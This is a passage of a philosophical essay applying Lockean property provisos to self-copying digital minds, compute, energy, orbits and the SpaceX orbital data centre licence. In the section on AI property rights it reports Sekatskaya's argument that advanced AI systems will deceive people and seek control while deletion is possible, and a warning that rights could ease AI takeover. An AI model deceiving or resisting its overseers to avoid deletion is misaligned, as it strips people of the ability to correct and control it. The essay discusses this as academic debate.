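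Weakening titles instead of abolishing them might preserve more of ordinary ownership. Spafford considers letting people acquire the strongest set of rights that could not leave anyone worse off, but he thinks this set might be too small to interest libertarians. A copy that only wants to keep running might be satisfied with a right to use its site, without the power to rent it out or leave it empty. Even this right would fail Spafford's test if a founder wanted the same site, so this approach would also require relaxing the test.

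### Crowding people out without owning anything

Even if the lineage gave up its titles, some of these objections would remain, because its copies would still fill the sites. In Mack's example, a ring of people traps someone without touching her or owning the ground, which shows why a proviso may need to limit use as well as appropriation.

*Eric Mack's Response to Peter Vallentyne* describes the core idea of the proviso as a limit on how people acquire property, how they use it, or both. Mack admits that there is complex debate about the baseline and about which kind of harm counts.

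Mack bases his version of the proviso on self-ownership. According to Attas, Mack thinks that owning yourself includes being able to use your powers in the world, and that others can take this ability away without touching you. An island's owner therefore may not keep a shipwrecked stranger off it. As Spafford explains, Mack sees this as a restriction on what people may do with their property, not as a reduction in what they own. The same reasoning can apply to how people use their bodies, since people who form a ring around someone disable her in much the same way as an owner who fences her in.

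The nine founders are a harder case. Each has a site where it can think, work and deal with others. If Mack's proviso also protects the power to copy oneself, the lineage has disabled all nine by month 10. But it has also disabled its own members, since none of them can make another copy either. Nobody could satisfy a condition that protected unlimited copying in a limited space, so it is more reasonable to protect only the ability to act in the world.

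On that understanding the nine have no complaint while their sites work. But suppose one founder's site burns out in month 11. Nobody has attacked the founder, but it can do nothing, because every other site has a mind running on it. This case is very close to the ring. Mack's proviso would presumably require somebody to make room, perhaps by pausing for part of each day, even though none of the copies owns its site or caused the fire. The other eight founders would have the same duty as the copies, unless the lineage owes more because it is the reason there are no empty sites.

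Spafford's doorway case seems to allow the stranded founder to push a copy aside, because the founder wants the site and not the copy. But the person in the doorway loses only her place, whereas a copy with nowhere else to go would stop running. Spafford could still protect the copy, since his principle gives the founder and the copy each a claim to be no worse off than the other. Taking turns would respect both claims. A founder that already had a working site could not push a copy off its site to get a second one.

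### No condition at all

Libertarians who reject any proviso, such as Rothbard and Narveson, would stop asking what people might have had otherwise.

They argue that if nobody has a right to site 500, a copy that starts running there takes nothing that belongs to anyone. Narveson understands ownership as a right to act without interference, and he holds that people can interfere only with something already going on. The nine founders were not using the free sites, so on this view the copy does not interfere with them. A founder that had planned to put a copy on site 500 in month 11 has lost an opportunity, but it has no more been wronged than a library reader who arrives just after someone else has taken the last free table.

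*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* defends Narveson by granting Cohen's argument that nobody can satisfy Nozick's proviso and giving up the proviso instead of private property. This has the advantage that owners can be sure what they own. A copy that claims a site in month 3 does not lose part of its title in month 10 because of what other minds did in the meantime, and nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

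On Narveson's account, a person must do something with a thing to become its first owner, and merely announcing ownership is not enough. The first founder therefore could not have claimed all the free sites in month 0, though copying gets around this limit just as it gets around Locke's.

According to Spafford, even some opponents of the proviso, including the philosopher Edward Feser, recognise that completely unrestricted appropriation would let someone acquire the whole Earth and oblige everyone else to starve, and they adjust their theories to avoid this. Other opponents can reply that no one will ever be in a position to do it. That reply is reasonable for human beings but not for the lineage, because it needs only ten months to take every free site.

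Someone could also ruin resources without owning them. Suppose that in month 9 the lineage burns out all 479 sites that are still free to get one day's extra energy. No one is using them, so on Narveson's account the lineage has not interfered with anybody, even if all nine founders were going to start copying the next day. Cohen objected in a reply to Narveson that if liberty matters because people have plans they want to carry out, it is hard to see why only the plans already under way should count. Attas thinks nobody can have a power to acquire things alone without regard to how this affects others. The burnt sites are a good reason to agree with him, even for someone who thinks the lineage may keep the sites it uses.

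The table gives the verdicts for month 10, assuming that all nine founders have working sites and would now like to make copies.

| What we compare the nine founders' position with | What they would have had | Verdict on the lineage's 991 sites |
|---|---|---|
| A world where nobody owns anything | One site each, with copies running on the rest | The lineage may keep them, but perhaps not leave them idle |
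| A world where one of the nine copied itself first | 991 sites for that founder and one for each of the others | Each of the nine has a complaint, but the lineage cannot satisfy them all |
| A world where all ten copied from the start, or shared the sites equally | 100 sites each | The lineage has 891 too many |
| A world where the lineage's founder never existed | Their own sites and 991 free ones | The lineage owns none of them, but the nine do not own their sites either |
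| A world where each founder can use its own powers | A site to run on | The lineage may keep them unless a founder's own site fails |
| Nothing, because there is no proviso | Not relevant | The lineage owns them all |

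## Which claims to compute, energy and space the condition covers

So far the 1,000 sites have been places that nobody made, each ready to run a mind. A real digital mind would need a computer, electricity to run it and somewhere to put it. Companies usually make computers from materials that they or their suppliers already own, whereas nobody made sunlight, orbits or land. The proviso limits only the taking of unowned things, so a lineage might satisfy it even if it owned most of the world's computers, but might violate it by claiming all the best places to collect sunlight.

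### Computers that someone built

Nozick imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Some patients may die without it, but the researcher has not violated the proviso, because anyone else can get the same chemicals and he did not make them scarce. Someone who bought his whole stock of the drug would not violate it either. Nozick compares the researcher to the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation, who eats easily available food to stay alive. The surgeon's meals deprive the patients of nothing. Whether an appropriation violates the proviso depends on how it affects other people, so a very unequal outcome is not enough.

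Suppose the lineage built its sites from ordinary sand and metal, on plentiful land. The latecomers arrive in month 12 and find every computer in use. If the lineage had never existed, they would have found the same sand and metal, and they can still have as much as they like. They therefore have no complaint under Nozick's proviso, however much computing the lineage owns. Someone may still owe them help for other reasons. The verdicts against the lineage in the 1,000-site example apply to sites it found, not to sites it built from plentiful materials.

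Chips fail this test when they require a scarce material. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but some chips also need rarer materials such as gallium, nearly all of which China refines. Suppose every chip needs a gram of some metal, and the only deposit is unowned and contains one kilogram. If the lineage digs up 991 grams and makes 991 chips, it has made the chips itself but has also taken metal that others needed to make their own. Its chips are then more like the water in Nozick's desert than the researcher's drug. The lineage could avoid this result by showing that a plentiful metal works just as well, but not by buying the scarce metal from other miners, since Nozick forbids people to buy up a supply that they were not allowed to appropriate.

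Most chip shortages have a different cause. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a rival would need many years to build one. If the lineage bought all of ASML's machines, nobody else could make such chips for a long time. But the machines are products too, so on Nozick's reasoning this is like buying the researcher's whole stock of the drug. That comparison is hard to accept when the buyer can double its numbers every month while its rivals spend ten years designing a machine. Still, the rivals' complaint is about monopoly, and competition law would deal with it better than a rule about unowned things.

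A lineage that could make any number of chips would still face a shortage, because it would soon need more energy and space. Each chip takes up space and uses electricity for as long as it runs.

### Energy

Burning a tonne of coal leaves none of it for anyone else. The first claimant to a deposit acquires it by finding it and digging, and the proviso applies to that claim as usual. But nearly every known deposit of coal, gas or uranium on Earth already belongs to a company or a state, so fast-copying minds would have to buy their fuel. They would not be making original claims, though they could inherit defects in the sellers' titles.

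Sunlight resembles Locke's river in that nobody can use up tomorrow's supply today. But a solar panel takes all the light that falls on it and shades whatever is behind it for as long as it stands there, so claiming sunlight means claiming a place to catch it.

The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, but a lineage of minds that doubled every month would soon need the rest. If the lineage started with one mind and each member used a kilowatt, then by month 48 it would need as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. By month 79 it would need more than the Sun's entire output, even though about 60% of the Sun's light would still have been free in month 77.

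The lineage's claim to sunlight depends on whether the light would otherwise reach the Earth. If its collectors blocked that light, they would deprive people of something they use every day, and even Nozick's weaker proviso would forbid this without full compensation. Nobody is using the light that would miss the Earth, so the lineage could collect it without leaving anyone worse off until others were able to collect it themselves. From then on, it would have to make room for them or compensate them, as with any other early find.

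Latecomers must also be able to reach a substitute. Sunlight near Mercury does not help a latecomer that cannot leave the Earth, and a lineage that has filled the space nearby cannot justify its claim by pointing to sunlight farther out that latecomers cannot reach.

### Land, orbits and radio frequencies

A mind that occupies land keeps others off it but usually leaves it usable afterwards. Mining is an exception because it removes the ore, although people can recycle much of the metal.

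Unlike a plot of land, an orbit is a path, which a satellite travels along at several kilometres a second. Thousands of satellites can fly at the same altitude if they keep out of one another's way, but the room to do this safely is limited. A dead satellite can spoil an orbit for everyone, since it can no longer steer and a collision would scatter fragments. At an altitude of 1,000 km, these fragments can stay in orbit for centuries. An operator that left them there would be taking safe room from later users without owning the orbit, much like a lineage that burned out free sites for a day's extra energy.

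The best orbits for computing are also scarce. In a "dawn-dusk" orbit, a satellite follows the boundary between day and night, so its solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time. A mind that could pause while in the Earth's shadow might accept a worse orbit, but it would run for fewer hours.

Radio frequencies are a stranger case. In *Some General Remarks on Private Property*, Alabbar and Block (2026) ask what property could be if it includes land, ideas and even radio frequencies. Transmitting on a frequency doesn't wear it out, and the frequency is free again as soon as the transmitter stops. But two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place can make each other's signals unreadable. Someone first claims a frequency by transmitting on it, or in practice by getting a licence to do so. Lasers are a good substitute for radio between satellites, but clouds make them less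 reliable for reaching the ground.

### How much a small act acquires

Nozick asks whether a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own the plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. He also asks whether the astronaut gets the smallest area that the work makes more orderly, and whether someone could acquire wild land just by studying it from a high-flying aeroplane. He says that building a fence would presumably make someone the owner of only the fence and the ground beneath it.

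The most believable answer is that the astronaut owns only the plot. This also fits Alabbar and Block's definition of homesteading (their term for original appropriation) as the first use of an unowned object, since a machine that works one hectare of Mars has not used the rest of the planet.

If an astronaut claims land on Mars, this answer leaves almost all of the planet free. But a self-copying machine and its copies could acquire all of it under the same answer, one hectare at a time, without anyone claiming the whole planet. If each machine worked one hectare and their number doubled every month, they would run out of Martian land in month 34.

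Nozick's example of pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea also has a different result if what is added can copy itself. Landing one small machine on Mars should not give its sender the planet, because the machine is as insignificant there as the juice is in the sea. But the machine turns the rock around it into more machines, so it does not remain a tiny part of the planet. If each drop of juice could turn seawater into tomato juice, the pourer would have a much stronger claim to the result, but everyone else would also have much more reason to stop him.

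Nozick also considers whether the unpleasantness of the work is what entitles people to own the things they improve. He mentions the cartoon characters in *The Yellow Submarine*, who trail flowers behind them without effort, and asks whether they would have a weaker claim to the flowers. Someone who launches one machine and returns three years later to find a planet full of them has made about as little effort. If the machines are minds, they did the work themselves, and the sender's claim looks weaker still.

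A worker might instead own only the value their work adds. The lineage could then keep the value its machines have beyond that of the bare rock, but would owe others something for the rock. Nozick doubts that such a scheme can work, but it would at least stop a copier from acquiring valuable ore by doing a trivial amount of work on it.

### What the law allowed at the end of 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out most of these arguments for claiming places. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Because the article mentions only countries, a few people have argued that companies and individuals may claim land. Most space lawyers disagree, because a state would have to recognise and enforce any private title. Article VI also makes states responsible for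 what their companies do in space.

Under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, all states may use space, and under Article VIII, launching an object does not change who owns it. Everyone therefore has a liberty-right to use an orbit and can own the satellites they put there, but nobody can own the orbit. In the 1,000-site example, a similar rule would let each copy own its computer and run it on site 500. A copy that removed its computer could not keep the site empty or charge rent for it.

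Ownership of resources extracted in space is more contentious. A 2015 United States law lets citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids or elsewhere in space, and states that the country is not thereby claiming sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. More than fifty countries have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020. Section 10 says that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Section 11 provides for temporary "safety zones", in which operators give notice of their activities and coordinate with others to avoid harmful interference.

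Laws that let a miner own what it extracts, but not the asteroid itself, are close to Locke's view of acorns, which belong to whoever gathers them while the tree stays in common. With a human mining company, this distinction leaves a good deal for others, because the company will leave most of an asteroid alone. A self-copying machine could turn the whole asteroid into computers and might lawfully own all of them without owning the asteroid. None of these laws requires a miner to leave enough and as good for others. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for equitable sharing of the benefits, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

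The rules for radio frequencies and satellite orbits are more detailed. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes them as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access. In practice, most satellite systems get priority by filing first, and later systems have to coordinate around them. A filing lapses unless the operator starts using the frequencies within seven years, and large constellations must then meet further deadlines. But for some frequencies, the ITU reserves a position in geostationary orbit for every country, even if the country cannot use it yet. These reservations protect countries that arrive late, much as setting aside 100 sites in month 0 would have protected the latecomers.

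### A licence for a million satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American companies' use of radio frequencies, to let it launch up to one million satellites as orbital data centres, a system it later named Starmind. The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026), so SpaceX was asking to launch up to about 59 times as many.

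The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes SpaceX's plan for satellites that would orbit at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km and communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX asked to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines and from the bond that an operator forfeits if it misses them. It also asked to use certain radio frequencies on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", which means that it must not disturb other users and cannot complain if they disturb it. SpaceX therefore wanted a liberty-right to the frequencies without a claim-right.

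The most detailed objection came from Amazon's competing satellite internet business, Amazon Leo (2026), which argued in a petition to the FCC that SpaceX had no realistic plan to launch a million satellites. Operators worldwide launched 4,526 satellites in 2025, and at that rate the full system would take more than 220 years to launch. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would then have to replace 200,000 a year. Amazon accused SpaceX of "warehousing", which the FCC defines as keeping preemptive rights to frequencies and orbits without being fully committed to using them. SpaceX had itself told the FCC that bonds should be large enough to deter speculative applications.

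Amazon also argued that a system of this size, if SpaceX did build it, would shut others out. Later operators would have to plan around satellites at almost every altitude in low orbit, and anyone launching to a higher orbit would have to find a way through them. This would make SpaceX the "gatekeeper to space". Even if SpaceX safely disposed of 99% of the satellites, 10,000 would remain as hazards.

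Amazon does not mention Locke, but its complaint about warehousing resembles his spoilage limit, since it concerns orbits that SpaceX might claim and leave empty. Its complaint about shutting others out resembles the proviso. SpaceX could answer the first complaint by launching faster, but this would make the second more serious. Amazon has a commercial interest in both. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr replied that Amazon should worry about its own constellation, which would fall about 1,000 satellites short of its next deadline, as Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Not Receptive to Amazon's Petition to Deny SpaceX Application* (2026) reports.

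Other objectors had less to gain. After SpaceX dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering", the Center for Space Environmentalism said that the company had failed to address risks that would build up over generations. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted a review of the effects of launches and re-entering satellites, and of how light affects astronomy.

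The FCC approved much of the application on November 25, 2026, and deferred the rest. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) gives the deadlines.

| Deadline | Share of the total required | Satellites, if SpaceX builds a million |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | One satellite | 1 |
| November 2035 | 10% | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 50% | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

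The FCC also narrowed the claim. It had asked SpaceX whether the company wanted specific orbits or more flexibility, and the licence covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. That is about a third of the range SpaceX applied for. But the FCC required no bond and said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency could take astronomy into account.

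SpaceX may never come close to a million satellites. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life. Canales used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the application. But other companies have similar plans. Smith cites a list of nine, five of them American. So far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application.

Starmind is a company's computer network, not a lineage of digital minds, but it shows how existing rules would treat a very large early claim. The FCC designed its deadlines for an operator that claims too much and builds too slowly. A lineage that started with one satellite and doubled every month would pass a million in month 20, more than five years before SpaceX has to launch its first. It would easily meet every deadline. The deadlines do least to prevent the risk that it would leave no room for others.

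Other operators would also have to steer around the lineage's satellites whether or not it owned their orbits. Only a proviso on use would address this, as with the people in Mack's ring.

### Proposals to let AI systems own property

Under existing law, a company or a person owns Starmind's computers and any AI system that runs on them. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that advanced AI systems will deceive people and try to take control as long as people can delete them at will. She therefore wants to change the law so that deletion is a crime and each AI system owns its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing resources it needs to exist. This property would be inalienable, as a person's right to bodily integrity is.

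Sekatskaya's proposal gives a mind much stronger protection than ordinary ownership does. The man with the last water hole has to share his water. But if a copy's computer counts as part of its body, it is protected like a kidney, which nobody has to share, and the latecomers could not demand even an hour a day on it, however badly they needed it. The protection covers only what the mind needs to exist, so a copy with spare computers would own those in the ordinary way and might have to give some up.

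Copying makes the proposal difficult to apply. If every new copy is entitled to the computing resources it needs, a founder can create entitlements as fast as it can copy itself, and somebody has to supply the hardware. Latecomers would also be entitled to computers, although none were available. Sekatskaya recognises that society would have to decide how to count agents that can copy themselves, but leaves this to a later debate. Until someone settles it, her proposal seems safest for minds that already have hardware.

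MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are more cautious. They see a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans for harm, partly because these rights would give them peaceful ways to pursue their goals. But they warn that some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take over. They also identify a problem with political rights that is much like Sekatskaya's. If each running copy of an AI had one vote, the digital beings that copied themselves fastest would hold most political power.

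### Early claims beyond the Earth

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that a race for resources in space could follow. They compare it with the growth of Russia, which had an advantage in military technology, increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still holds much of that land. In space, they say, one country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance without fighting anyone, and even without making any other country or company worse off in absolute terms.

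Nozick's weaker proviso permits almost exactly this. If nobody else is using the asteroids and the leader's industry makes everyone a little richer, those left behind have lost only the chance to claim asteroids themselves. Their complaint is that they are now at the leader's mercy. Layman's reading of Locke can account for that complaint because it is concerned with freedom from arbitrary power.

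Claims to other star systems might last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light, enough to send one to every galaxy within reach, would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. They also think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, partly because a defender could surround its system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at such speeds. If so, whoever arrived first could keep a system indefinitely. They acknowledge that there is no standard analysis of this question, so the claim about defence is fairly speculative.

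One proposal is to restrict claims to resources in space before the race for them begins. Countries could ban owning or using these resources, require United Nations approval for it, or at least agree on norms against grabbing them. Missions beyond the Solar System could require a high degree of international consensus. The limits could be temporary, or could begin only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. That threshold might be too late if minds copy themselves quickly. A space economy that doubled every month would grow from 1% of the Earth's present economy to match it in less than seven months, and countries would have to start enforcing the agreement within that time.

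Agreeing early also helps because, while nobody knows who will lead, each side may prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one side has won, it has little reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about the United States and China, but the ten founders in month 0 were in much the same position.

The agreement would also have to specify who counts as a claimant. If each mind could claim up to one asteroid, a lineage could get a thousand asteroids by making a thousand copies. A limit would restrain the lineage only if it applied to its members' combined claims or to the total claimed by everyone.

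## Whether growth and trade make up for what was taken

People who claim land early usually improve it, and those who come later may gain more from the improvements than they lose by finding the land taken. Defenders of first movers rely heavily on this argument because it doesn't require anyone to have deserved to come first. If it applied to minds that copy themselves, one lineage could fill every site and still leave latecomers better off than they would have been with 1,000 empty sites.

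### Locke's ninety acres

In section 37 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke estimates that an acre of cultivated land produces at least ten times as much as an equally fertile acre left wild. Someone who encloses ten acres can live as well as he could have on a hundred acres of wilderness, so Locke concludes that this person gives ninety acres to mankind. Locke thinks the real ratio is nearer a hundred to one. In section 41 he adds that a king with a large, fertile territory in America has worse food, housing and clothing than a day labourer in England.

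The labourer is a good model for a latecomer, since he owns no land and still does well out of other people's. But he does well because farmers need his labour, and latecomers to a world where minds can be copied cheaply may have nothing that anyone needs.

The farmer leaves ninety acres for others only if he stops at ten. Suppose that in month 0 the first founder finds a way to run ten minds on each site and tells everyone how to do it. The 1,000 sites can now hold 10,000 minds, and each mind claims only the room it uses. In month 12 the lineage has 4,096 members and 5,895 places are free, so all 100 latecomers can run. By month 14 the lineage has filled the rest. If each site could run 100 minds, there would be room until month 17.

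An improvement therefore helps latecomers only if they arrive before the copies catch up. Leaving room for latecomers indefinitely would require another tenfold improvement every 3.3 months.

### When leaving things alone ruins them

Schmidtz goes further than Locke and argues that the proviso can require people to appropriate. He describes fishermen in the Philippines and Tonga who pour bleach onto coral reefs. The bleach suffocates the fish, which float to the surface, but it also kills the coral. A fisherman who holds back can't save the reef for his children, because other fishermen will still bleach it. To save it, one owner or a group must have the right to keep others out. When a resource is scarce, leaving it open to everyone can fail to leave enough and as good for others.

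Whether this helps a fast copier depends on what would have happened to the sites without it. An empty site does not decay, so if the lineage had stopped copying in month 9, the 479 free sites would still have been there for the latecomers in month 12. The lineage's own copying was the only threat to them, so the lineage is more like the fishermen with the bleach than an owner who protects the reef.

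If two lineages are instead copying at the same speed, any site that one leaves empty goes to the other, so holding back saves nothing for latecomers. This may excuse a lineage for claiming sites too, but latecomers don't benefit, since they find every site full either way. A claimant protects the stock only if it leaves more for others than they would have had without it. A founder that fenced off 100 sites in month 6 and kept them for latecomers would pass this test, so Schmidtz's argument supports the founder's claim even though Locke's rule against waste does not.

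A resource can be protected without giving all of it to whoever comes first. In one of Schmidtz's examples, the peoples of Labrador divided their hunting grounds among families once the fur trade had made beavers scarce. Meat was still plentiful, so a trespasser could kill a beaver and eat it, as long as he left the pelt for the owner. A similar rule for sites might let latecomers run on a copy's site while the copy was paused, as long as the copy could return whenever it liked. Under a medieval custom called stinting, villagers could keep livestock only in proportion to the land they held. If the ten founders had adopted such a custom in month 0, when each held one site, none could have made more copies than any other.

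Schmidtz accepts that a single claim may look arbitrary, but he thinks it can still be justified as a permitted move in a game that is good for people overall. He cites the legal scholar Carol Rose, who argues that a clear rule of first possession encourages discovery and reduces disputes. But the rule can't encourage the discovery of sites that everyone already knows about, and among minds that can copy themselves, it mainly encourages copying.

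### How long latecomers would have to wait

Schmidtz's best evidence that latecomers gain is historical. Two-thirds of the 104 settlers who founded Jamestown, Virginia, in 1607 died before their first winter, and even the poorest people today can expect to live decades longer than the settlers did. He concludes that if anyone had a right to compensation, it would be the first appropriators. But these gains took centuries, and the latecomers in the 1,000-site example arrive two months after the last free site is taken.

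Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, points out that Schmidtz's argument works only if time passes. In the very short run the supply is fixed, so whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. Makovi uses this against the proviso, arguing that people need property precisely when there is not enough for everyone, and that a proviso nobody can meet at such times would defeat the purpose of property. But his point about time is also a problem for anyone who defends fast claims by appealing to growth.

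Suppose a latecomer without a site earns a tenth of what a site produces. If nobody had claimed the sites, it would have had the whole output of an unimproved one, so it breaks even only when output per site has risen tenfold. That takes about 116 years at 2% annual growth, or a little over three years if output doubles every year.

Growth that fast may be possible. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with enough hardware could think thousands of times faster than humans, which might compress a century of improvements into months. This supports the lineage's case, but the case assumes that the latecomer can still earn a tenth of a site's output at the end, and its share may shrink as the copies get better at the same work.

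In *Enough and as Good*, Kogelmann (2018) uses a formal model to compare how well people fare under a lax proviso, which restricts first appropriation little or not at all, and under the left-libertarians' equal-share proviso. Under assumptions Kogelmann considers plausible, the lax proviso better serves the aims behind left-libertarianism.

This is awkward for people who defend equal shares for their effects, though not for those who think everyone is entitled to an equal share however rich they become. It may also matter less when minds multiply quickly, because the loss from reserving resources depends on how long they stand idle. If the founders reserve 100 sites for people who will arrive in fifty years, they lose 5,000 site-years of use, but if they reserve them only from month 10 to month 12, they lose fewer than 17. A rule that wastes a great deal among humans might therefore waste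 very little among digital minds, though Kogelmann's model is not about copying.

### What a latecomer has to sell

John Sanders, whom Schmidtz quotes, observes that rules of first appropriation stop latecomers only from being the first to own property, not from acquiring it later. But to buy or rent property, latecomers must have something to offer in return.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, human wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Wages still stay positive, and on average end up higher than before. Humans may keep some jobs because the computing is worth more elsewhere, such as in fusion energy or defence against asteroids, two examples from Restrepo quoted in Fortune (2026).

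In this model, growth benefits people who own no computers, although they receive a vanishing share of it. But humans have an advantage over digital latecomers, because a human who does a job saves the computing it would otherwise have needed, while a latecomer needs computing to work. Restrepo does not discuss digital latecomers, but his reasoning suggests that one that worked exactly as well as a copy would earn just enough to rent the computer it ran on.

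Economists often point out that trade can benefit even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything, because she can specialise in what she does least badly. This applies to someone who can live without trading, but a latecomer needs a site before it can do anything, and an owner who provides one gives up the work a copy could have done there.

Suppose a mind on an unimproved site produces 10 units of goods a month, and the lineage's improvements raise this to 100, which is Locke's ratio of ten to one. If nobody had claimed the sites, each latecomer would have had 10 units a month. Now it has to rent a site, and no copy will pause for less than the 100 units it could have produced itself. Suppose also, for simplicity, that pausing is harmless and running costs nothing.

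| Latecomer's situation | It produces | Rent | It keeps | Compared with unclaimed sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a skill the copies lack, and owners compete | 130 | 100 | 30 | Gains 20 |
| It works exactly as well as a copy | 100 | 100 | 0 | Loses 10 |
| It has the skill, but the owners act as one | 130 | Up to 130 | As little as 0 | May lose 10 |

To break even when owners compete, a latecomer has to produce 110 units, so it must be 10% more productive than a copy. If the lineage had claimed the sites without improving them, the latecomer would have had to be twice as productive as a copy, so the improvement helps a latecomer with a rare skill. It doesn't help a latecomer that is only as productive as a copy, because the rent has risen as much as its output. A rare skill may not stay valuable for long, since once one member of the lineage has learned it, every new copy of that member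 will have it too.

The lineage and the nine founders could easily compensate the latecomers. The 1,000 sites produce 100,000 units a month, and giving each latecomer 10 units would take 1% of that. But 10 units would rent a site for only about three days a month. In three days a latecomer could produce as much as it would have in a whole month on an unimproved site, so it would have lost no goods, but it would have lost nine-tenths of its running time. If it values running, the lineage's higher output does not make up for that loss.

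### Enough for everyone

In *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the philosopher Fabian Wendt proposes a version of the proviso that does not depend on what people would have had otherwise. People pursue projects, and for almost all projects they need resources they can count on having. Wendt thinks this justifies the practice of private property, but only if the practice enables everyone to pursue projects. His sufficiency proviso requires that everyone have enough, though not equal amounts.

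Wendt applies this test to the practice as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which of the lineage's claims went too far. In his view, people may get what they need by exchange, as a gift or by claiming it first. He thinks a basic income might be one way to satisfy the proviso, but leaves open whether a society without a state could also satisfy it. Virginia Tech's *Fabian Wendt publishes on the project pursuit argument for self-ownership* (2022) describes a later version, in which private property is a convention that has to meet this threshold.

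The nine founders have no complaint under this proviso, because each has a site where it can pursue its projects. The latecomers do, because a mind that never runs cannot pursue anything. Suppose a mind needs to run half the time to have enough. The 1,000 sites can then support 2,000 minds, and there are only 1,100 in month 12, so the owners could satisfy the proviso by sharing time on their sites. But if the copies also shared their sites with new copies, a single doubling of the lineage would bring the total to 2,091, more than the sites can support.

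Wendt requires the practice to provide enough only if it can do so without undermining the point of having private property. Once there are more minds than the sites can support, it cannot provide enough for all. A lineage might then escape its obligations to latecomers by copying itself past the limit. The best answer is probably to count rules about copying as part of the practice, because Wendt's proviso is about the practice's design, and a practice that let one lineage copy itself until there was not enough for everyone would be badly designed.

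*The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* argues that Wendt's libertarian premises do not establish the sufficiency proviso. *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* argues that the proviso demands too little, because Wendt's concern for people as pursuers of projects assumes equal concern for each of them, and equal concern supports equal shares unless there is some further reason to depart from them. The second objection is hard to answer in the 1,000-site example. If a copy and a latecomer have the same needs and matter equally, it is not clear why one should run all the time and the other only half the time.

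### Depending on other people's choices

Someone who has enough may have it only because a rich neighbour is generous. In 2021 van der Vossen argued that the proviso exists to prevent this kind of dependence. Spafford explains that van der Vossen considers a person "subjected" with respect to a right to the extent that she can exercise it only if others let her. To avoid this, people need permission to do what living their lives requires, protection against losing that permission, and a real opportunity to use it.

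The proviso protects the right to acquire property. A latecomer can exercise that right without anyone's agreement if there is free land, but if a cartel owns everything, she can acquire only what the cartel is willing to part with. Van der Vossen thinks a competitive labour market can protect her as free land does. If one employer turns her away, many others will pay her for her work, so she does not depend on any particular person. A market with only one employer would not protect her in this way. Nor would wealth, since a sole owner could make every latecomer rich and they would all still depend on it.

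A market with many copies in it can be less competitive than it looks, because a latecomer's chance of finding a willing owner depends on the number of independent decisions, not the number of owners. Suppose there are 991 copies, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to make room for a given latecomer. If the copies decide independently, the latecomer has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one that is willing. If they all reason the same way and reach the same decision, its chance is 1%.

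Even independent owners may not be enough. Employers compete for workers whose work is worth more than it costs them, so a labour market can replace free land only for latecomers that can offer such work. A copy that rents its site to an equally productive latecomer gives up 100 units of output and can get at most 100 in rent, so it gains nothing by renting. The latecomer can ask 991 owners, but it still depends on the goodwill of one of them.

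Guzman and Munger (2013), in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, argue that bargains made out of desperation are not "euvoluntary", or truly voluntary. Someone who buys water to avoid dying of thirst consents only in the ordinary sense. Guzman and Munger think such an exchange is still just in a competitive market, but may be unjust when there is only one buyer and one seller. A latecomer that cannot run without renting a site is in much the same position as the thirsty buyer, so on their view the justice of its rent would depend heavily on whether the copies compete to rent sites out.

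Spafford argues that competition cannot solve the problem, even with thousands of employers. Suppose X and Y have claimed everything between them, and Z arrives with nothing.

1. If only Y is willing to hire Z, then Z depends on Y's choice. Y's claim violates the proviso, so Y does not own what it claimed.
2. If both are willing, Z does not depend on either. But if X had refused, Y would have been back in the first situation. Y's power to appropriate therefore depends on X's choice, so X's claim violates the proviso.
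3. If a third owner, W, is also willing to hire Z, Y no longer depends on X. But X's power to appropriate now depends on W. However many owners we add, the same problem arises for the newest one.

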